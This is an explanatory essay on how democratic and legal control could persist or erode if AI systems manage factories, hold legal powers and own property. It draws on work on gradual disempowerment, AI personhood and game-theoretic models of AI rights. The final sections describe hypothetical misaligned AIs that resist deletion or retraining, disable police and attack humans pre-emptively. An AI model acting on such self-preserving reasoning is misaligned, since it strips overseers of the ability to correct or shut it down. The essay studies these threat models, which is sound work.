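# Policy levers that remain if AI systems run factories, hold legal powers and own wealth

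## What it would mean for AI to run factories, hold legal powers and own wealth

A handover of economic and legal power to artificial intelligence (AI) would involve three steps. First, AI systems would direct industrial production, deciding what factories make and how. Second, they would hold legal powers, either as legal persons or as the authority that makes public decisions. Third, they would own assets such as buildings, machines and shares. No society has taken all three steps, which could happen separately and in any order. The policy question is which powers governments and citizens could still use before, during and after each step. This question also matters to people who expect the AI systems to work well, because some observers would consider the handover a loss of democratic control even if factories ran smoothly and nobody broke the law.

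Most of these systems are AI agents, which pursue a goal through many actions without a human directing each one. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of an agent that plans a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into steps, looks for a hotel within the budget, books the flights through a web browser and downloads the boarding passes. An agent running a factory would take many more steps and handle much larger sums.

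### One factory in three stages

In a hypothetical company that makes electric motors in a plant full of robots, an AI at first does only the scheduling. Every night it assigns each robot its coils to wind the next day, and a plant manager approves or changes the plan. The manager gives the orders and answers to directors elected by the shareholders. If a motor catches fire, the buyer sues the company, which may in turn pursue the software supplier. The profit goes to the shareholders. Using the AI changes nothing in law that using a better spreadsheet wouldn't. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) classes industrial robot arms as advanced tools for much the same reason, since their failures trace back to specific technical faults that product liability, the maker's duty to pay for harm from defective goods, can deal with.

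In the second stage the AI manages the plant. It buys copper, accepts orders, sets prices and books the maintenance firm. It needs no new legal status to do this. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, points out that electronic agents already conclude trades and negotiate contracts, and that the law treats an algorithm's error as the error of whoever uses it. The AI's contracts therefore bind the company, and injured people still sue the company. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, describes a new California law that bars defendants from pleading that their AI acted autonomously. The shareholders still receive the profit, but the AI now gives the orders. The directors can formally overrule it at any time, but they might see a page of figures once a month while the AI makes thousands of decisions a day, and the people who knew how to run the plant by hand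 may have left.

Lawsuits also become harder. A developer trained the underlying model, a second firm adapted it, a third installed it and the motor company relied on it. Each may have taken reasonable care. The Law Commission worries about such cases, in which an autonomous system causes harm and "no natural or legal person is liable".

The third stage begins when the AI owns the factory through a company. Suppose the founders transfer the plant to a new company whose rules leave every decision to the AI, and a second company run by the same AI comes to hold the shares. Courts, regulators and legislatures can still give the company orders, but nobody inside it has the authority to overrule the AI. An injured customer can sue the company but can collect only what it has. The company also keeps its profit, which the AI can spend on another factory. Lawyers disagree about how much of this arrangement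 present law would allow. *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites a 2019 argument that autonomous code can control a legal entity through private arrangements alone. Idaho and Utah, however, have declared that AI is not a legal person.

In the second stage, an AI controls the factory without owning it. Control is deciding what an asset does, while ownership is the legal right to the asset and its income. If a six-year-old inherits a factory, she owns it but her guardian controls it. Roman law also separated the two in the *peculium*, a fund that a slave could trade with although he was not a legal person and the fund still belonged to his master. Chesterman notes that some legal scholars use it as a model for AI. Ownership is recorded in deeds and share registers, but control can pass to an AI without anyone signing anything. A statute that forbids AI to own property would not apply to the second-stage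 factory.

### Persons, companies and public offices

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Natural persons are human beings, who have rights of their own. Juristic (or "juridical") persons are entities such as companies, to which the state gives legal powers for practical reasons. Kalantry, following the legal scholar Jessica Berg, explains that legal personhood for companies lets people pool their capital in one enterprise and gives anyone the enterprise harms an entity to sue. The arrangement includes limited liability, which means that a company's owners do not pay its debts from their own property. A shareholder who put $1,000 into the motor company can lose only that $1,000, even if the company's motors burn down many houses.

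The law has long let something other than a human own a factory. The motor company owned its plant from the first day. This troubles few people, because humans direct the company and hold its shares, sometimes through other companies and funds. Much of Chesterman's case against AI personhood is that a company's decisions ultimately trace back to human agents and shareholders, whereas an AI's actions may be opaque even to its creators. Some juristic persons, such as temples in India and a river in New Zealand, have no shareholders, but people have to represent the river.

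The Law Commission observes that different kinds of legal person can also hold different bundles of rights and obligations. *How to Count AIs* proposes a small bundle for an "A-corp", a single legal actor made up of many short-lived AI systems. At a minimum, it could hold property in its own name, make enforceable contracts, and sue and be sued. Ning and Ding would reserve a "qualified" personhood for systems with long-term goals and deep ties to human society, such as the autonomous infrastructure of a city.

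A bundle of legal powers can grow after the state grants it. American companies began with powers such as owning property and going to court. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) recounts that the Supreme Court affirmed in 2010 that freedom of speech applies to corporations, and ruled in 2014 that privately held corporations have a right to the free exercise of religion. If a legislature let an AI-run company own a motor factory, courts might later rule that the company also has a right to pay for political advertising.

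The most practical objection to any such bundle is that the AI may not have enough money to compensate the people it harms. Chesterman argues that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say the car itself should pay for an accident, which wouldn't help the victim if the car owned nothing. Lawmakers could require the AI to carry insurance or a fund. Kalantry replies that nobody can guarantee the fund would be large enough, because the scale of possible harm is unknown, and that the developer will almost always have more money. Courts can set limited liability aside and reach the owners' property, known as "piercing the corporate veil", but they seldom do, and in the third-stage factory the owner would be another company. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could give AI legal personality but none has to, and that all of them should refrain for now.

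The other kind of legal power is authority over public decisions, which an AI can exercise without being a legal person. Suppose the agency that licenses the motor factory lets an AI decide the applications. The agency still issues the licences in its own name, a neighbour who objects to the fumes sues the agency, and the responsible minister can legally take the task back. This arrangement transfers no income, but it makes the state depend on AI for the decisions it would use to restrain the factory. If the officials who used to read the applications have left, the minister's right to take the task back is about as hard to use as the directors' right to overrule the AI that manages the plant.

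### Three questions to ask of a policy lever

A policy lever is a power that a government or its citizens can use to change what AI systems do, own or control. Examples include taxes, licences, court orders, rules about who may hold shares, and the switch at the electricity substation. An intervention point is a moment in the handover to AI when a given lever still works. For example, a rule that humans must hold the shares of every company is easy to pass while no AI-owned company exists. Once such a company exists, enforcing the rule means taking property from a legal person that can go to court to keep it.

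Policy levers differ in who has the legal power to use them, whether they still have a physical or financial effect, and whether anyone can use them in time.

Suppose a safety inspector orders the motor factory to close because its robots have injured someone. In the first stage, the manager switches off the line and the matter takes an afternoon. In the third stage, the inspector may have the same legal power, but the company has no human officer who could lose a job or go to prison for ignoring the order. Its effect therefore depends on somebody being able to cut the electricity or lock the gate. If the region's hospitals and water pumps run on those motors, the closure also hurts the public, perhaps more than it hurts the company, so governments will hesitate to order it even if they can.

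A court can collect a fine without sending anyone to the factory, but only if the company keeps its money where the court can reach it. Dissolving the company is the most drastic remedy and probably the slowest. During months of proceedings, an AI that controls the accounts could sell the machines to a company abroad.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, explains why timing might become the main difficulty. Technology could speed up greatly while elections, court calendars and human thought keep their current pace. In the paper's thought experiment, the technological change of the past century happens as it did, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it. The paper adds that some measures, such as agreements to share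 power and reforms of slow institutions, are feasible only if work on them begins before the acceleration.

### How fast capabilities are growing

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives AI agents the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a human needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

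In March 2025 the longest tasks AI models could finish took a human about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026 with much longer tasks. Recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). At that rate it grows tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and was set to apply generally two years later.

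METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, based on how long it would take a capable person who is new to the project and knows little about it. A horizon of a working week therefore does not mean that a model can work unattended for a week or take over the motor factory. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Models are also weak at judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

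*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) casts more doubt on METR's figures by comparing them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At an 80% success rate, an extrapolation of METR's chart gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate of about twelve minutes.

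A gap of 133 times is only seven doublings, or a little over two years at METR's pace. Naam's other claim, that horizons on real work are also growing far more slowly than the chart implies, matters more for policy. If he is right, governments have more than two extra years, though nobody can yet say how many more.

The three stages of the factory depend on these numbers to different degrees. Scheduling looks much like the tasks METR sets, but managing a plant includes a lot of work that doesn't, such as deciding whether to trust a new supplier. How quickly robots could build more robots is a separate question. Ownership hardly depends on capability, because even a mediocre AI could own a factory if the law allowed it.

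### What kinds of evidence exist

Nobody has observed a complete handover to AI, so all the evidence about how the policy levers would fare is indirect. Some of it consists of arguments about why governments serve their citizens, which depend on their premises. Economists and game theorists have also modelled AI that owns property and industry that expands itself, but their results depend on the payoffs and growth rates they assumed. Statutes and draft bills show what would be lawful on paper, but courts have hardly tested them. Kalantry knew of no court that had granted AI personhood.

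Field trials come closer to this scenario because they put AI in charge of actual shops, machines and official tasks, but people set the terms and can end the experiment. Governments have long restrained industry and have recently begun to restrain AI, in both cases by acting against firms that humans own. The remaining comparison is with states that live on oil or other resources, where the government's income does not depend on its people's work, although humans still decide who gets the money.

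## The argument that democratic control can be lost without a catastrophe

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control to AI slowly. Companies, ministries and households replace people with AI one job at a time, because the AI is better or cheaper, until people have little influence left over the economy, the state or culture. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI disobeying. Most other warnings about losing control to AI describe a sudden event, such as a system that deceives its developers and then seizes power.

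### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures mostly produce things people want. Kulveit and colleagues call these systems "fairly aligned" with human preferences. They don't claim that the systems are just or satisfy everybody, and they think the alignment could disappear.

People maintain democratic control deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. They also maintain it without intending to, because the systems they live under need them. A customer in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she can pay for it because she also does work that somebody needs. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century.

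Governments need people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this need made states more responsive. A country that wanted skilled workers had to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its secret police, and they can refuse an order or join a coup.

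Pensioners look like a counterexample to the idea that governments only look after people they need. Governments don't need them as workers or soldiers, yet most rich democracies pay them a pension. Pensioners can defend their pensions because they vote, and because the officials who count the votes and pay out the money are people who follow the law. So votes can protect people the state doesn't need, at least while it still needs other people. No country has tested this with a population it didn't need at all, although states that live on oil and don't need their citizens' taxes come close.

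### What changes when AI does the work

The most important premise is that people lose influence over institutions that no longer depend on them. Suppose 500 people worked in the motor factory before the robots arrived. They could strike, and any politician who hoped to win the town had to think about them. Their income tax helped pay for the local school, which taught skills used at the factory. An AI-run factory pays tax too, perhaps more, but the government can now collect the money without keeping 500 people healthy, educated or content.

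Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complex work. Someone still has to know which sum to do on a calculator. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that judgment as well. Employers also have reasons to replace staff quickly. They have to pay a minimum wage and social security contributions for people but not for an AI, and they can copy an AI, while a human expert takes years to train. People who expect a trade to vanish stop learning it, which makes their replacement more likely.

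Wages might give no warning. In a simplified model in the paper, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete.

Inside the state, AI would replace people who can resist orders. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a clerk can bend a cruel rule, but an automated police force might do neither. Better surveillance could also let a government stop a protest before it starts. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, the laws may become too complicated for citizens to use without AI.

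AI would also make it easier to profit from activities that already harm people. An industry that damages its customers may struggle to recruit good staff today, but it could run as many competent AI workers as it can pay for.

This argument depends on AI improving until it can replace people nearly everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) fairly criticizes theories of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress, though the progress doesn't have to be fast. METR's measurements fit the assumption so far. If Naam is right that time horizons on real work grow much more slowly, the problem will arrive later. A permanent halt well short of human ability would prevent most of the problem.

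### How losses in one place spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't count on the state to protect them from the economy, or on public opinion to protect them from the state, because influence between these systems can just as easily work against people. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing people with AI has the same reason to lobby for rules that allow it, and more money to lobby with after each replacement.

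Fixing an economic problem can create a political one. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now rely on the government for their income, and it no longer needs their taxes. This remedy works only if the political system stays responsive to people, but it removes one reason for the system to stay responsive.

Public opinion may also become a weaker check on AI. Harmful ideas have always needed human followers, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. Once AI systems write and recommend much of what people read, an idea could spread whether or not it helped the people who believed it. Voters would then rely on opinions AI had helped form when deciding how much power AI should have.

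Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In what they call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food, land or energy because AI systems outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, meaning an irrecoverable loss of humanity's potential, and think it could plausibly end in extinction. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance of extinction by this route at 50%. That figure is a personal judgment, and extinction requires several steps that they only sketch. The claim about democracy requires only that voters lose control over the rules while staying comfortable, so a reader can accept it and still doubt the extinction forecast.

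### Limits on AI, and what their proposers concede

The most direct measures Kulveit and colleagues propose are restrictions on AI. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, bar AI from acting autonomously in some domains, restrict its ownership of assets or participation in markets, and tax AI-generated revenue progressively, using some of the money to subsidise human participation in key sectors. Kulveit and colleagues hope cultural norms against overly autonomous AI would support these laws.

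They concede that such measures often give up some of the value AI would produce, and that the more they give up, the more companies gain by getting round them. A country that adopts them alone may fall behind, so that people have the least say in the most powerful economies. The authors therefore expect limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps". A limit on what AI systems can own would also not affect the second-stage motor factory, because an AI runs it for human shareholders.

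Judging how urgently a stopgap is needed requires knowing how far the process has gone. The paper therefore proposes new statistics, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and the amount of money AI spends unsupervised. Governments could also track the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. But many of these systems have no outside reference point, so even if statisticians found that AI made 40% of large investment decisions, nobody would know whether the danger begins at 20% or 90%.

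Other proposals would strengthen people instead of restraining AI. They include faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests and keep up with other AI systems. According to the paper, more democracy may not always be the answer. Direct democracy could serve people worse in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to whatever shapes public opinion.

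Finally, they call for research into keeping whole societies of humans and AI systems aligned with human interests. They admit that they lack a compelling picture of success, and that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Well treated, but unable to change the rules

Suppose the AI companies pay their taxes, everyone in the motor town receives a generous income, crime is low, the hospitals are excellent and elections take place on schedule. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state much like this one, in which politicians formally decide but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the present law is. They compare people's cultural position in such a state with that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states.

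Among other things, the townspeople have lost the power to remove whoever is responsible if their treatment gets worse. This would worry even someone who cares only about how well people live.

The rest of the loss doesn't depend on anything getting worse. *Digital Domination* (2025) contrasts two ideas of freedom. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin defined negative liberty as the ability to "act unobstructed by others", and by that standard the townspeople are free. Republican liberty, which is unrelated to the American party, counts a person as unfree, or dominated, if someone else holds arbitrary power over her, whether or not they use it. On this view, a slave whose kind master leaves him alone for years is still unfree. A tax interferes with people, but it doesn't dominate them if they can vote it down.

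Someone who rejects the republican view can reasonably say that people would have nothing to complain about under a perfectly trustworthy AI. Democratic control would then be worth keeping only as insurance against the AI behaving badly. That insurance is still worth having, since nobody can guarantee how an AI will behave over several decades.

### Laws that are obeyed but cannot be enforced

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines people as being in control if they can choose goals that are "plausibly attainable" but would not come about by themselves, and can then achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it will happen whether or not anyone wants it to. This definition is broader than deciding what one asset does. Directing a factory is a means to some goals, but a person can sometimes reach her goals without directing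 anything.

They list four requirements for being in control:

- People must be able to set goals and change them later.
- They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
- They need enough capacity to overcome whatever gets in the way, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety.
- Anyone or anything they rely on must have goals that fit with theirs.

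An electorate might have laws that the AI companies obey but that it could no longer enforce. Parliament limits the fumes from the motor factory, the AI stays within the limit year after year, and voters get what they wanted. But if the AI would have kept the fumes low anyway, the law had no effect.

The case is harder if the AI complies because its developers trained it to respect the law. Chin and colleagues allow that people can be in control through others whose goals match their own. A delivery company doesn't steer its drivers' trucks, but it can offer a bonus for punctual delivery and stop paying a driver who dumps the parcels in a ditch. The electorate has no comparable way to influence the AI. It can learn about the fumes, provided the measurements are honest, and it can pass a stricter law, but it can't intervene if the AI ignores that law, so it controls only what the AI is willing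 to go along with.

They use the example of a thermostat to explain why nobody might notice. A heater too weak for a blizzard can keep a room at 20°C through a mild autumn, so a thermometer gives the same reading as it would with a powerful heater. The equivalent of a blizzard would be a law that the AI companies had reason to resist, such as one transferring their factories to public ownership. Until parliament passes such a law, a country that could enforce it will have the same record of compliance as one that couldn't. This is the main reason to count the handover as a loss of control even when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

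Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to a particular group and level. These voters have kept control over fumes but lost control over who owns industry. Chin and colleagues add that a society with no way to remove leaders who threaten its foundations might no longer count as democratic. They deliberately leave "plausibly" and "reliably" to be judged case by case, so the definition can be used to identify where an electorate is weak, but it sets no threshold below which democracy has ended.

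### The Pope's objection to AI personhood

Enforcement usually works by finding a person whom a court can punish or an employer can dismiss. AI personhood might make that person harder to find. Pope Leo XIV raised this objection in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), an address on 30 October to a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

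Leo XIV said that machines are tools, not persons. In his view, they have no body, do not experience joy or pain, and do not know from the inside what responsibility means. He also warned that proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personality risk obscuring human responsibility, and that people who suffer harm could face what the English text calls "a faceless entity". This warning holds even if he is wrong about what machines experience, because an AI that felt pain could still help the people who built it and profit from it avoid responsibility.

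Companies have people behind them. This weakens one reply a supporter of AI personhood could make, that companies are faceless too and victims sue them all the time. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans read as mockery of the democracy movement. Chin and colleagues report that a generative AI tool had allegedly produced the slogan, and that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, some of whom signed off without opening the attachments. Human review failed badly, but the company still had a chief executive to dismiss. The third-stage motor factory, which an AI owns and runs, would have nobody in that position.

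Courts can choose to keep responsibility with the people and companies behind an AI. Chin and colleagues cite a recent German ruling on Google's AI-written search summaries. The ruling made the company that designs, trains and operates such a system liable for damage caused by statements the system generates.

Responsibility can fade even if the law refuses AI personhood, because a company's human directors may merely approve what its AI has decided. Leo XIV partly addresses this case with a separate demand that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. A director who signs without reading would not meet that standard.

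### Do companies and central banks already rule without voters?

Democracies have long delegated important decisions to bodies that voters don't direct. Shareholders and managers decide where to build factories. Central banks set interest rates, and governments deliberately keep elected politicians out of the decision. If voters remain in control despite this, they might also remain in control after delegating decisions to AI. This is an objection to the premise that people lose influence over whatever no longer depends on their participation.

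Central banks are the better comparison, because legislatures made them independent on purpose. Congress wrote the mandate of the US Federal Reserve and can rewrite it, and the president and the Senate choose its governors. Voters have less control over the European Central Bank, since changing its basic mandate requires a treaty amendment that every member state must ratify. But both banks consist of people who are subject to the law. If a governor refused to leave at the end of her term, her staff would stop taking her orders, and the police would remove her if necessary.

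Delegation by itself is not a loss of control, and the argument Kulveit and colleagues make doesn't depend on it being one. The argument still holds where AI has also replaced staff and police. A legislature could give an AI central bank the same statute as a human one, but the statute would give the legislature less control if nobody outside the AI could run the payment system.

A more pessimistic version of the objection concerns companies. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that democracies already fail, by design, to hold economic power to account. It quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote in 1944 that "American voters were powerless against owners". This claim contradicts the opening premise that institutions are fairly well aligned with what people want.

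Polanyi's line is too strong as a description of the present, since voters in many countries have won minimum wages, safety rules and restrictions on tobacco against owners' wishes. But if the pessimists are even partly right, people have less control to lose, and the levers available against AI companies are weaker in practice than they look. This is hardly reassuring, because *Algorithmic A-Legality* itself concludes that autonomous AI in a capitalist society will not be open to meaningful democratic oversight.

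### Would obedient AI keep humans in charge?

One objection is that humans still direct the economy if every AI does what its owner tells it. Losing human labour need not then mean losing human influence, since owners might keep their influence without working. They would also have a motive to keep it. *How to Count AIs* acknowledges as a limitation that the human owner of an A-corp, the AI-run legal entity it proposes, would not readily let an AI use the A-corp's assets for private goals that differ from the owner's.

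On this account, the humans who stay in charge are the owners, and most voters own little. An economy in which a few thousand people command obedient AI systems would not be democratic, even though machines would not rule it. Even the owners may have less choice than they appear to. By late 2025, three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supplied an estimated 88% of the market through which businesses connect their software to language models, according to figures that Chin and colleagues cite. A fault in one supplier's model could therefore disrupt thousands of firms at once, regardless of their owners' instructions.

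Competition puts pressure on owners too. An owner who checks every decision runs a slower company than one who lets the AI decide. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that companies will replace human managers with AI without anyone intending to give up authority, because holding back would immediately put them at an economic disadvantage. Once AI sets the pace, companies need still more AI to keep up. Owners would then keep the right to give orders but understand too little of the business to give useful ones. Great initial wealth may not protect them either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

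The objection substantially weakens the prediction that humanity as a whole will lose control, because some humans will remain in charge if developers can make AI obedient and owners stay attentive. But it leaves the conclusion about democracy largely unchanged. *How to Count AIs* itself predicts that the remedies for some kinds of disempowerment will be political, and gradual disempowerment would weaken those remedies.

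### Could voters choose the handover and take it back?

Voters might decide that AI governs better than politicians and vote to let it govern. That would be a democratic choice, and if they could reverse it, it would be strange to call it a loss of democratic control. This is an objection to the claims that the losses reinforce one another and that the result is "effectively irreversible".

Voters' consent only partly resolves the problem of losing democratic control. A majority can vote to abolish elections, but that leaves the next generation without a choice. Voters may also never face a clear decision. If thousands of firms and offices each hand over a few tasks to AI to keep up with their competitors, AI could end up running the country without a vote on whether it should.

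Reversal is possible early on. The payments company Klarna slowed its hiring sharply after introducing an AI assistant that, it reported, did the work of 700 customer service agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases. Chin and colleagues recount that the chief executive conceded the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna could reverse course because there were still people who knew how to do the work, and because a payments company can survive a bad year.

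Neither condition would necessarily hold after a long handover. Chin and colleagues also cite three randomised trials in which people worked with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They then solved 57% of fraction problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Solving fractions differs greatly from running a national electricity grid, but the result suggests that skills can fade with disuse. A country trying to take back control of its grid would need engineers who had practised without AI, and it would have to accept worse service while they relearned the job. It would also fall behind any rivals that kept their AI.

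The claim that the loss of control would be irreversible is the least well supported part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate when it would become irreversible. They list the tipping points as an open research question and believe that people can still intervene now. The argument still supports a conditional warning that voters can reverse the handover for as long as somebody other than the AI can do the work and enforce the decision. Chin and colleagues advise organisations to give AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps, to give it less when it does worse than the people it replaced, and to keep a fallback in case they must stop using it. For a government, that would mean paying inspectors, engineers and police officers to stay in practice at jobs that AI may already do better, and defending the expense in every budget.

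## Game-theoretic models of AI property rights, and the case against them

Kulveit and colleagues would restrict what AI systems may own, because property would add to their power over people. By contrast, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that letting capable AIs make contracts, hold property and sue would make a catastrophic conflict with humans less likely. Their argument concerns survival rather than democracy, but the rights they would grant are roughly those an AI would need to own the motor factory, so it matters to any legislature deciding whether to allow such ownership.

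The argument concerns AIs with three features. They pursue goals that people don't want them to, which researchers call misalignment. They can predict how people will respond to their actions. And they are moderately powerful, meaning they have some chance of escaping or overthrowing human control but also a real chance of losing. The argument applies whether or not they are conscious.

### Why each side would attack first

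Under present law an AI system is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it. Salib and Goldstein expect owners to do so whenever a better system is available. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. An AI that foresees being deleted or retrained has a reason to resist. Because the police and the government would back the owner, the AI also has a reason to disable them. People who foresee this resistance then have a reason to act against the AI first.

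Salib and Goldstein model a two-player game between humans and AIs. Each player can either attack, which means trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The numbers show how much of what it wants each player gets.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

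If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting and nothing by ignoring them. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding off. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best move leads to a worse result for both. Mutual attack is also the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing its own move alone.

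Only the order of the payoffs matters here, and it rests on four assumptions: a successful attacker takes what the loser would have used, fighting destroys resources, striking is better than being struck, and two attacks destroy more than one. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, including one in which each side would choose peace if it could be sure the other would too. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. If relations with AI turn out to be milder, there is less conflict for property rights to prevent.

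Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

### Turning one fight into many small trades

An ordinary sale is a prisoner's dilemma too. Suppose an honest sale leaves buyer and seller with 3 each, while no sale leaves them with 1 each. If one keeps the bargain and the other cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. Without courts, neither will risk a deal. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, a broken deal leaves each side with 2, and keeping the bargain becomes the best choice for both.

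Humans and AIs can't rely on a contract not to attack each other, since a successful attack would leave no court to sue in. Contracts for a vaccine or computing time could work, but at present an AI can't make them, because its customer may refuse to pay and its owner may confiscate whatever it earns. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition as an example of confiscation deterring trade. It took all the assets of its victims, many of them merchants, until foreign traders grew reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. The proposal would give AIs three rights: to make contracts, to own the proceeds, and to sue anyone who damages them or their property. Without the right to sue for damage, people could extract good terms from an AI by threatening to destroy it.

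An attack can happen only once, but trade can continue. After 1,667 rounds at 3 a round, honest trade is worth more than the 5,000 prize for a successful attack.

The article's appendix works through a three-round version with smaller numbers. In each round, each side gains 4 if both keep their contract and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, the honest side gains 3 and the cheat gains 2. Either side can instead attack, which ends the game. A lone attacker finishes with 10 and its victim with 0, but if both attack, each finishes with 2.

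The players reason backwards from the end. If they have traded honestly twice, each has 8 when round three begins. Another honest trade would bring that to 12, while cheating or attacking would bring it to only 10, so each side does best by trading if the other trades too. In round two, each side has 4 and can expect to finish with 12 by trading, which is again better than 10. The same comparison holds in round one, so both trade from the start.

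Peace depends on honest trade in round one. If both sides cheated in that round, each would have 1 and could reach at most 9 by trading honestly afterwards. Attacking would then look better, so both would attack and each would finish with 2. Peace would also fail in a game of only two rounds, because two honest trades bring each side just 8.

### Why a right not to be harmed falls short

Most campaigns for the rights of nonhumans seek protection from cruelty. The AI equivalent would forbid owners to delete an AI or change its goals, but still let them make it work all day on their business. In the model, this right leads humans to exploit AIs they would otherwise have destroyed. The humans' payoff falls from 5,000 to 3,500, while the payoff for AIs that obey rises from zero to 1,500.

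This solves the problem only because there is 5,000 to divide. The AIs prefer 1,500 to the 1,000 they would get from a war, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. Since the AIs need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, the total has to exceed 4,000. Salib and Goldstein rerun the game with a prize of 3,999, as if attacks cost somewhat more, and no division satisfies both sides. Nobody will know the true figure in advance, so nobody could rely on such a right to prevent a war.

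AIs would also have trouble believing the promise. Humans lose whatever AIs gain from a right against harm, so they will be tempted to take it back. Humans might even attack early because they expect AIs to grow stronger, a situation political scientists call a Thucydides Trap. Trade, by contrast, gives humans a selfish reason to keep their word. This is the best part of the argument, and it holds even if the 1,667-round figure is meaningless.

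### How much trust and patience the model needs

Mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when trade is possible. If the AIs are sure that humans are about to attack, they still do better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein recognise this and call the new game a stag hunt, in which cooperation gives the best outcome but only for players who trust each other. They argue that the payoffs favour cooperation by a standard test called risk dominance. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant move is the one with the higher average payoff if the other player is equally likely to cooperate or attack.

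By that test, trading and attacking tie in the three-round example. Depending on what the other player does, a trader gets 12 or 0 and an attacker gets 10 or 2, so both average 6. In the long game, trade is the better bet only if it is worth more than 6,000, which takes 2,000 rounds instead of 1,667. The difference is small, but it means that suspicious players need a large advantage from trade rather than a slight one.

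They also need patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less, and write that including it would generally just require more rounds. That holds only if the players are very patient. If each round counts for a fixed percentage less than the one before, even an endless series of payments of 3 has a limited value, which stays below 5,000 unless the reduction is less than 0.06% a round. A risk that trade will break down has the same effect. With one round a day, the players could tolerate a breakdown risk of about 20% a year, but with one round a month, less than 1%. These figures are only illustrative, like the ones they come from. In general, trade must be large or frequent compared with what a winner could seize.

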